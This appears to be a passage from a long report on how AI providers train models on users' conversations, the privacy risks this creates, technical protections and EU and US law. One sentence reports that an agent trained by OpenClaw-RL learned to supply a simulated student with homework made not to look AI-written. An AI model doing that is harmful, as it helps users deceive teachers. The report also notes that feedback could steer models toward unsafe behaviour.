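|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
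| Rewrites without seeing the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without a persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the complaints or personas. Rewriting replies without the complaint raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and including it added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the complaints added only 0.5 points and the personas 0.9. In this experiment, people's reactions mainly taught the model their preferences and did little to improve its general ability.

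When the model also saw a persona while answering, the overall scores rose to 54.9% for rewrites and 52.5% for rewards. Ten human judges preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Training on pairs worked better than imitating the preferred replies. User-guided rewrites improved the overall score by more than 20 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

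Jin and colleagues also trained Llama on 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions, with a simulated user pointing out the first wrong step. Its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human annotators had already located the errors, so the experiment assumed that users' corrections would be right.

#### The privacy cost of a persona

A provider can use a single complaint without knowing what else the person has written, but to build a persona it has to keep that person's conversations linked. OpenAI would have to write the persona before it separates conversations from accounts, or keep a label that still links that person's conversations afterward.

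The persona is meant to describe only what kind of replies the user likes, but the model that writes it reads a long history of the user's messages. Some habits are also distinctive. Jin and colleagues found people who repeatedly role-played with the same characters. A persona describing someone who always wants explicit constants and refuses proofs by contradiction might identify the mathematician to her colleagues, even if it doesn't name her. The paper mentions protecting privacy only as future work.

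#### Methods from 2026

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both rewrites and personas. The model looks again at the reply in the log, once with the user's next message in view and once without it. For each token, it calculates

advantage = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. When the complaint is included in the model's context, the extra words become less probable, so training discourages them. If a word's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.06, its advantage would be about −2.3. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would barely move and the model would learn almost nothing.

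Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Qwen3-8B also became slightly worse at the hard prompts when trained on randomly chosen conversations. Simply imitating the replies in the logs cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, partly because many of the replies came from older models. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through their feedback, and call for transparency and consent.

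*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) trains an agent while people use it. A judging model looks at what happened after each action, such as a correction or a failed command, and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. The judge also turns any useful correction into a written hint for training. With both scores and hints, the agent adapted to three simulated users after an average of 10.3 sessions when they shared one model and 15.0 when each had a separate one. The shared model took 14.1 sessions with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone.

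The users were all language models doing school mathematics tasks, so the method might produce results more slowly with real people. It rewards what users want, whether or not it is good for them. For example, one model played a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the agent learned to provide it.

A model can also learn different things from clicks than from corrections. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved the agent's recommendations, while training on what they said in the conversation mainly improved how it dealt with their concerns.

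### Training on the user's final version

Tencent's code completion system, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), goes further and trains the model to write what the user finally kept. When a programmer pauses between two blocks of code, the system saves both blocks and monitors the gap between them. Once the programmer moves on to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is now in the gap as the right answer. Another model shortens this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and filters remove errors, passwords and personal information.

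The next step is supervised fine-tuning, not RL. The model learns to produce the user's code from the surrounding code, even if the user rejected its suggestion and typed everything by hand.

Tencent trained a fairly small model on 50,000 such examples from its CodeBuddy tool, which more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used daily. Over five months of improvements to the system, the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. It also rose for users outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

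Dong and colleagues say openly that they want to capture "unpublished" expert knowledge from private work, and they see access to it as an advantage over competitors. They also say that live sessions need rigorous de-identification to protect privacy and proprietary logic. These aims conflict because proprietary logic, such as the invoicing company's rule for rounding tax, is the kind of knowledge the system is designed to learn.

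### Compared with building environments

| Method | What it takes from the user | Speed | Risk of carrying over private content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and accepted suggestions | A judgement of the model's own output | Hours in Cursor's live system | Usually low |
| Written corrections | The correction and the conversation before it | Could be fast, since nobody has to build a task | Medium to high, depending on the method |
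| The user's final version | The finished work | Could be fast, but needs careful filtering | High |
| RL environment | A problem, its starting files and sometimes a solution | Slower, since someone has to build and test the task | Depends on how much private material the model sees |

The risk ratings are inferences from how the methods work, because none of these studies measured how much private text their models could repeat.

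Live training leaves users little time to opt out. With a five-hour cycle, a session from the morning could affect a model released that evening. But reactions to an old model are of limited use in a live system like Cursor's, whereas a hard problem from the same session could still become a practice task years later.

Users' reactions are also an unreliable measure of difficult work. The mathematician can recognise a bad objection to her lemma, but she may approve a long proof without noticing an error in it. A provider that wants a model to prove new theorems would gain more from a training environment with a proof checker. Users' reactions are better suited to teaching style, tone and when to stay quiet.

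A thumbs-down on the assistant's objection would make similar objections less likely without adding her explanation to the model. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would do much the same, since it only adjusts the probabilities of words in the original reply. User-guided rewrites are riskier because the assistant would revise its objection after reading her explanation, so the new reply could contain her argument. Training would then teach the model to give that reply without first seeing the explanation, and someone who later asks about a similar lemma might receive her reasoning.

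## How to keep a conversation out of training

Nearly every training method described so far starts from a session the provider has stored. The surest way to keep a conversation out of training is therefore to prevent the provider from receiving it, and the next best is to prevent the provider from storing it. Any later control applies to data the provider already holds, so the user depends on the provider to enforce it.

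### Running a model locally

If the mathematician runs a model on her own computer, no provider receives her unpublished proof. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run downloadable models this way. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider AI features less of a concern when all the computing happens on the user's device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the US digital rights group EFF).

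She still has to check that the tool is running locally, because Ollama also has a cloud mode. Wu's September 2026 blog post, *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise*, warns that an assistant can run its model locally and still send the user's text to a web search, a remote tool or a hosted workspace. Local use also makes her responsible for security. Wu accepts that a well-run provider may protect data better than a researcher's laptop with an unencrypted disk and a forgotten cloud backup.

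The other drawbacks of self-hosting are cost and quality. The cheapest complete machine that the security company Dragos lists for it costs $6,950, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary. Dragos thinks that for most teams only the most sensitive work justifies it. Wu also concedes that the leading cloud models are better at hard problems, which are the ones an expert most wants help with.

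### Sending only an abstracted question

As a compromise, Wu suggests keeping drafts and notes on a local machine and sending a cloud model "the abstracted question, not the whole draft". This would work well for the programmer whose invoicing software gets the tax wrong by a cent. She can reproduce the fault in ten lines of code for an invented shop that sells two items at 12 cents, then ask what is wrong. The provider would receive a common rounding problem and nothing from her company's repository.

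Abstraction works less well for the mathematician, who can't ask whether her conjecture about divisibility is true without disclosing it. She could ask about general techniques for proving divisibility, but she would get less specific help. Abstraction protects the material around a question, so it fails when the question itself is the valuable part. A series of harmless-looking questions from one account could also reveal where a project is heading.

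### Zero data retention

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't store their prompts or the replies after answering, and that its staff cannot review their content. The mathematician can't get this protection with a personal ChatGPT subscription.

Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. Wu quotes OpenAI's developer documentation as saying that some API services "may still store application state" under zero retention. If a customer connects a remote tool, the data sent to it is subject to the retention rules of the company that runs it.

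Safety monitoring is the main reason providers give for keeping more data. OpenAI has proposed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several requests. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, though the customer still has to trust that the automated system reports nothing else.

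A large test in 2026 showed that some providers had ignored zero-retention settings. Over several months, researchers at Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a decoy key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone opened the address or tried the key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. Moore (2026) reports the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, including breaches at three providers.

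In two of the breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*. Separately, a Chinese laboratory's system extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts it received, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The Chinese company MiniMax later acknowledged that its security software had saved addresses from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. It said it found no other disclosure of prompts or replies in the requests it checked.

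Many of the prompts had passed through intermediaries. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to other companies' models, responded by dropping three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of these removals were precautions rather than responses to proven violations. Every company that forwards a request can read it, and a privacy setting protects it only from companies that honour the setting. OpenRouter's account setting against training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them.

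Direct contracts can fail too. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data despite promising zero retention in their contract.

None of these incidents is evidence of training on the retained prompts. But the decoys work only if someone opens the address or uses the key, so they would not have detected a provider that stored prompts and trained on them. A customer with zero retention therefore still has to trust the provider and every company between them.

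### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to replace some of that trust with a technical check. Encryption usually protects a prompt on its way to the provider and in storage. But the prompt is still readable in the computer's memory while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running inside, and checking that statement is called attestation.

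Google's Private AI Compute uses this method to run Gemini models on private data from phones. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe how it works:

1. A Google server starts its software inside an enclave, and the processor signs a report identifying that software.
2. Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks on Google's network, checks the report. If the software is the approved version, Borg Prime issues the server a temporary token.
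3. The phone encrypts the user's request with a public key that came with its software.
4. A separate system called Keystore holds the matching private key. It decrypts data for the server only if the server presents a valid token.
5. The server forwards the request through other protected machines to Google's AI chips, which run the model. The machines verify each other before they exchange data.
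6. The reply returns to the phone through the encrypted channel.

The servers do not write user data to disk, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says they discard it when the session ends. Relays run by other companies also hide the phone's network address. If all of this works as described, no log remains that Google could use to build a training task.

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it behaves well. A program could answer correctly while copying every prompt to an outside log, and the hardware would still correctly report that this program was running. Someone has to inspect the code, so Google publishes a fingerprint of each program, a short string that changes if the program changes. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a log of such fingerprints makes it hard to hide a malicious version but doesn't guarantee that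 anyone has examined the software. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

The user also has to trust whoever approves the software. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days on their reviews and concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to an altered server that copied the data elsewhere. The reviewers consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because the chips have to process the data unencrypted. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a modern AI model.

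Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders check more. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection, and Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved. In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres, where it keeps a permanent ledger of the machines. The evidence about components that an attacker could use to steal data comes from hardware made by at least two independent vendors. Users still rely on Apple not to approve software that misuses their data, but researchers can search the software Apple publishes for code that saves prompts.

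Hardware and operators can also fail. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a flaw in AMD's firmware, disclosed in April 2026, that could have let a malicious host system undermine the protection; Google had already installed a fix. At Phala, a small provider that sells only confidential computing, attackers reached requests because a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) also describes an attack on NEAR AI through a flaw in software inside the enclave. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these smaller providers share. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a serious weakness in another provider's encryption.

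Kang's group proposes to prove mathematically that the software can't leak. One of its proofs shows that a simple program for running Llama 2 models can't create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one private channel. A proof like this is stronger evidence than an audit, but the program is much simpler than the software that runs a leading assistant.

Neither Apple's nor Google's service is a general research assistant. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began testing confidential computing for its leading models with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Kerner reports that Cohere already sells a version to companies and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check it for logging.

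### Consent flags and data lineage

Most sessions arrive through ordinary accounts, and the provider keeps them. The provider's internal records then determine whether the user's privacy choices have any effect. Engineers copy sessions into datasets, and software turns those into tasks and traces, so the user's permission has to be recorded with each copy and everything made from it, as well as in the account settings.

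One way to keep a conversation out of training is to give every session an identifier and attach a consent flag (a record of the user's training choice), the permitted purposes and an expiry date. All copies keep the identifier, and anything made from the session, such as a Lean statement or a saved proof, lists the identifiers of its sources. This record of where data came from is called data lineage. Anything made from several sessions takes the strictest of their permissions, so if a task combines two people's sessions, either person's opt-out excludes it from future training. Before each training run, software looks up the current permissions instead of relying on copied flags that may be out of date.

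De-identification can break this chain if it removes the link between a conversation and the account whose settings apply to it. OpenAI could instead leave a random identifier on the conversation and store the table that matches identifiers to accounts in a system that researchers can't open. The data would be less anonymous, but the user could still withdraw it.

Providers can also separate product logs from research systems, so that researchers see only data that has passed the permission check. This prevents casual browsing and many mistakes, but it does not stop an approved process from exporting the wrong sessions. Access logs, which record who opened or copied data, discourage misuse and help later investigations, although an automated export of a million sessions may appear as a single entry. For the most sensitive data, a provider can require two people to approve access, as Google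 does for some crash reports from Private AI Compute.

Expiry dates remove data without the user having to ask, but they are effective only if they also apply to derived data. Deleting a chat after 30 days achieves little if a training task made from it remains in use for five years. All of these controls are better at preventing errors and misuse by rogue employees than at restraining the company, which can change its own rules.

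### When the opt-out comes too late

Suppose the mathematician finishes her session on May 3 with training switched on. By May 12, the provider has turned her fourth lemma into a Lean task. On May 20, a model in training attempts it 64 times, and the provider saves the three successful proofs. In early June, the provider uses them to fine-tune a second model. On June 10, she switches training off and deletes the chat.

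| Where her work is | What the provider can delete | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | The conversation | A legal or security hold, or a de-identified copy with no link to her account |
| Environment | The lemma in Lean, the grader and any hints | The task has no session identifier |
| Saved traces | The three proofs and any rewritten versions | A rewriting step dropped the identifier |
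| First model's weights | Nothing separately | Training has mixed the effect of her lemma with everything else |
| Second model's weights | Nothing separately | The same, and the model may never have seen the original task |

If the provider had complete lineage records, it could remove the log entry, the task and the traces fairly easily. Otherwise, it would have to search its datasets for the lemma. She might need to send the lemma again so the provider knew what to look for, and a search for her wording could miss the Lean version.

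Removing her lemma from the weights is much harder. If the first model's training consisted of 1,000 updates and the lemma appeared in the 400th, the provider could restore a copy from just before that update and redo roughly the last 60% of the run without it. The provider would also have to retrain the second model and any others that had learned from either one. A company is unlikely to do this voluntarily for one lemma, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises it in its terms.

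Researchers are looking for methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning. These usually train the model further so that it performs worse on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities, but the effect can be superficial. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Compressing the weights to four bits each, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, raised the figure to 83%.

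Unlearning is even harder after reinforcement learning. The provider could train the model not to state her lemma, but the lemma may also have made the model slightly better at a family of proofs. It is unclear how to isolate and remove that improvement.

### Removing personal details

A provider can de-identify sessions while preparing them for training or human review. Software can replace a name with a blank label, or with a consistent false name so that the conversation still makes sense. It can also make details vaguer, for example by changing "Utrecht" to "a European city". A language model can also rewrite the whole text.

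OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that marks eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In the model card for the public version, OpenAI (2026) reports that the filter found 98% of the personal information in a large artificial test set, measured in tokens. About 94% of what it marked was personal according to the test's labels, or 97% after OpenAI corrected them.

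Its results depend heavily on context. OpenAI also tested it on short sentences that first named the kind of information, as in "This is my home landline number", and on others that gave the information with no clue to what it was.

| Type of information | Found with a clue before it | Found with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 99% | 89% |
| Account number | 100% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 32% |
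| Password or other secret | 71% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 21% |
| All eight types | 86% | 58% |

On artificial medical and legal questions, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found about 80% of the personal information before any extra training on that kind of text. OpenAI uses a separately fine-tuned version internally, which may do better. OpenAI says the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

Even a filter that finds every name can leave enough detail to identify someone. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) tested a commercial filter from Microsoft Azure on descriptions of patients. It simulated an attacker who knew a few facts about a patient and tried to use them to find the matching record and learn more. By the paper's measure, the filter failed to protect 74% of the information.

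Language models have made such attacks easier. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested widely available models with web search on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published without the scientists' names. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a particular scientist. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched online accounts that belonged to the same person. At best, their system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. These accounts had long histories, so a single short chat would usually be harder to trace.

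Once a mathematician publishes a proof that she shared in an "anonymous" session, anyone who has that session can search for a lemma from it and find her name.

The lemma itself stays in the training data by design, since OpenAI wants to mask personal information "while preserving necessary context for utility". In one of its examples, the software masks the names, contact details and launch date in a business email, but a reader can still tell that the company is planning a product launch and has changed the schedule. A filter that also removed valuable ideas would have to recognise them, and would then delete the material that made the session useful for training. Users therefore have to trust the provider to protect their identity and to train on their ideas only with permission, even after de-identification.

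### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that are identical except for one record. A training process *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

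A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny additional allowance. Suppose training without the mathematician's record has a 1% chance of producing a model able to prove her lemma. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%, ignoring δ.

The training software calculates separately how each record would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise to hide the contribution of any single record.

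The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on what counts as a record. If a record is a short piece of text, a two-hour session may contain dozens of them, and for *k* records from the same person, ε grows to *k* × ε. With two records, the 1% chance in the example could rise to about 55% (e^4 is roughly 55). With three, the formula no longer rules out 100%. These are upper limits, and the actual chance may be lower, but a guarantee for each record can offer little assurance to someone who contributed many.

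Protection per user treats everything from one person as a single record. This requires a limit on each person's total contribution and usually more noise. If the provider turns a session into tasks and traces, they must all count towards that person's limit, so the provider also needs accurate records of where each one came from. Even then, if the mathematician's co-author discusses the same lemma from another account, the guarantee for her data does not cover his.

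In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). The protection applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to all of a user's data together. Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from training documents and detected no memorization of the 50 tokens that followed.

The model was much less capable than an ordinary one. Google said it was about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored about 11%, against about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size. The gap was smaller on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, at about 68% against 74%. The method is largely meant to keep a model from learning facts that appear in only a few documents, but a provider that trains on experts' sessions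 wants the model to learn rare information.

Differential privacy is easier to use for statistics than for training, because the provider needs only totals. Google uses it for some usage figures from Private AI Compute. There is no public evidence that any provider trains its main assistant on users' conversations with a differential privacy guarantee for each user, and users can't turn one on themselves. Anyone relying on such a guarantee would have to trust the provider to report the unit of protection honestly and apply the noise correctly.

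### Choosing among the controls

Ordinary users should switch training off before typing anything sensitive and avoid the feedback buttons in sensitive conversations. A temporary or incognito chat is reasonable for a single private question. Passwords and private web addresses should stay out of all cloud prompts. A local model is worth the trouble for material that would cause real harm if it leaked, provided the user has checked that the tool doesn't send data elsewhere.

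If one member of a research group pastes a joint draft into a personal account with training on, the draft can be used for training even if everyone else uses university accounts. The group should agree in advance which accounts to use and which ideas to keep off cloud services until publication. Unpublished conjectures are the best candidates for local models, while routine coding and literature questions can usually go to a stronger cloud model. Members should also save dated records of their account settings.

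A company can negotiate stronger protections. For valuable code, it should buy access directly from the provider, ask for zero retention, disable feedback buttons and check every connected tool. It can also plant decoy keys in its own prompts, as Dragos recommends, to catch some thefts. If the provider offers confidential computing, the company's software should verify the attestation before sending anything, and the contract should give an independent auditor access to the provider's code. If the provider has to keep sessions, the contract should require that deleting a session also deletes every task and trace made from it, and should specify what happens to models already trained on that data.

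## What the law requires on consent and disclosure

Few people can negotiate contract terms like these, so most users depend on a provider's standard terms and on the law. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to use anyone's personal data, including for training. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so whether training is legal there depends mostly on whether the company told its users the truth and followed the rules of states such as California.

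### Consent and legitimate interest in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, and two of them matter most for training. The first is consent, which must be a free, informed and active choice that the user can withdraw at any time. A setting that is on by default doesn't qualify, because someone who never opened the settings hasn't made an active choice.

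The second ground, legitimate interest, requires no permission. The company needs a good reason to use the data, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that reason. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, providers often rely on this ground for training, although it is legally disputed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how to apply the test to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides regulators and does not rule on any particular company. The test has three steps, which a regulator could apply to the mathematician's session as follows.

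1. **The interest.** It must be lawful, clearly described and real. The EDPB's own examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, so a provider would probably pass.
2. **Necessity.** The provider must have no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose just as effectively. A regulator could point to the many training tasks that developers have built without private chats, and the provider could reply that these are less realistic.
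3. **The balance.** The regulator weighs the provider's interest against the user's. It considers how sensitive the data is, how much the provider uses, and whether the user could reasonably expect it to be used for training.

The third step is the hardest to predict. The EDPB warns that users do not necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it, which is a problem for providers that put important terms in help articles. The opinion also cites a 2023 ruling against Meta, in which the EU Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But the court doubted that this interest could justify data use as extensive as Meta's, which users did not expect.

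A provider can improve its case with extra protections, such as masking names or offering an unconditional opt-out before any training begins. The EDPB also suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to object. If the provider had waited two months, the mathematician's opt-out on June 10 would have come in time to protect her May 3 session.

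Whenever a company relies on legitimate interest, people also have a right to object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This right covers old chats as well as new ones, whereas OpenAI doesn't promise that its opt-out applies to earlier chats. A European user with an unpublished proof in an old chat could therefore object to the use of that chat, and the unpublished proof would be a fairly good reason.

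### When a chat without a name is still personal data

Providers say they de-identify chats before training. The GDPR still applies if the chats are only pseudonymised, meaning that names have been removed but the data can be matched to people again using extra information, such as a table linking random identifiers to accounts. It does not cover anonymous data, which can no longer be linked to a person by any means someone is reasonably likely to use.

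In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about passing pseudonymised data to another organisation. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors, then sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them it would do this.

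The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them, because a person's opinions are closely linked to that person. It also held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data in its hands. But the agency still had to inform people, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation itself can identify them.

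The ruling applied a regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) points out that the GDPR has the same definition of personal data and the same duties to inform. The court sent the case back to a lower court without settling the original dispute.

Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, in which contractors read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their chats, so it doesn't matter whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. The same reasoning would apply if a provider sent de-identified sessions to an outside company that turns them into RL environments. That company might hold no personal data, but the provider would still have to tell users beforehand what kinds of companies receive their chats.

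Sessions also remain personal data for the provider as long as it can match them to accounts. If it destroys the link, it can argue that the sessions are anonymous. This argument is stronger for a session asking for a wedding speech than for one containing a lemma that the user later publishes, because the publication could identify the user.

### What regulators can do about unlawful training

If a company had no valid ground for training, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company can't separate that data from the rest, the EDPB says regulators may order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. Regulators should consider how serious the violation was, how much data it involved, and whether retraining would fix it. Deleting a leading model over one person's session would almost certainly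 be disproportionate, but deleting a training task and its saved traces would be much easier to justify.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. According to Constantin, €9 million of this was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the decision shows how one regulator read the GDPR but may not be settled law.

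The GDPR may not apply to the finished model. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Unlawful training does not by itself make it unlawful to operate such a model. Suppose a provider unlawfully turns the mathematician's lemma into a Lean task, and the model gets slightly better at similar proofs. A regulator could still punish the provider for using her session, but it would have little basis for acting against a model that contains nothing about her.

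The provider must support a claim of anonymity with records, such as risk assessments and the results of attacks on the model. If a regulator can't confirm from these records that the protections worked, it may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The user is therefore better off than in an ordinary lawsuit, where she would usually have to supply the evidence.

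### A proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may soon make legitimate interest easier to use. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced on October 21 that it had agreed its position on simplifying the rules. Its proposed Article 88bis would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two must negotiate. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

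Two days later, the Austrian privacy group noyb published a statement calling the proposal "digital expropriation". It argues that the text assumes companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for chats written decades ago. KIberblick believes that companies would still have to weigh users' interests, and that users could still object, because Article 88bis refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest. That seems the more natural reading, but noyb has a point that the safeguards mentioned in the text already exist. The proposal would give providers a clearer legal basis while adding very little for users.

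A second proposal, Article 25a, would write part of the 2025 ruling into the GDPR. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people it relates to. Companies that process data on a provider's behalf would still be covered.

### Public summaries of training data

Two laws require providers to describe their training data publicly. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary using a template from the European Commission. The template covers every stage of training, including post-training, and has a separate part for user data. In that part, the provider states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, such as prompts, and whether it trained on data from its other services. If it did either, it describes the services and the types of data in general terms.

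A completed summary could therefore show that a provider trained on text from its chatbot, but not how it chose the sessions or whether it made practice tasks from them. OpenAI's help articles already disclose about as much. A statement that the provider did not train on this text would be more useful, because a regulator could hold the provider to it. But the template has a separate part for synthetic data, where a provider might list a machine-written task without mentioning the user session it was based on.

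California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. Developers have to post a general summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, including:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them,
- roughly how many data points they contain,
- whether they include personal information or material under copyright,
- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

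The law counts testing and validation as training, so a provider that uses private sessions only as test items would have to include them in its summary.

King and colleagues expected AB 2013 to have limited effect because it requires only high-level summaries from developers and is hard to enforce. That seems right for finding out whether a provider trained on a particular session, since neither law requires a company to list individual conversations or tell a user that it used hers.

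### Broken promises and deleted models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A provider that promises not to train on a chat and then does so would be an obvious target. FTC staff warned in a February 2024 blog post that a company may also break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds. The agency used similar reasoning in 2004, when it accused the education company Gateway Learning of applying a revised privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one.

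Anthropic avoided the worst of these problems when it changed its terms in 2025, because it made users choose whether to allow training and did not apply the new terms to dormant chats. A provider that applied a new policy to years of old conversations without telling users would face much greater legal risk.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. King and colleagues count three cases in which it ordered a company to delete both the personal data and the algorithms trained on it. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos, after the FTC alleged that it had misled people about when it applied face recognition. A 2022 order against the company formerly called Weight Watchers concerned an app that collected children's data. The order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with that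 data.

If read literally, those words would cover a large language model trained on a single forbidden session. The FTC is unlikely to go that far, because the earlier cases involved smaller companies whose models depended heavily on the forbidden data. As of September 2025, when King and colleagues published their study, the agency had not acted against any large language model developer for a privacy violation. Its orders usually come from settlements, so courts have rarely tested the limits of this power.

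### What a user can ask for

Under the GDPR, users can ask a provider for a copy of their personal data, why it uses the data and what kinds of companies receive it. The provider normally has a month to answer. Users can also ask it to erase their data, subject to exceptions, and complain to a regulator if it refuses.

If a provider has cut the link between a user's session and her account, it may respond to a request about her data by saying it can no longer find that data. The GDPR does not oblige companies to keep identifying details just to answer such requests, but it does allow her to supply extra information that makes identification possible, such as a distinctive passage from the chat.

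The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal information, usually within 45 days. They can also stop a company from selling or sharing it, but this doesn't help much with training, because a provider that trains its own model on its users' chats is not selling them. King and colleagues note that the law does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data. It also doesn't cover properly de-identified data if the company publicly commits not to identify people again.

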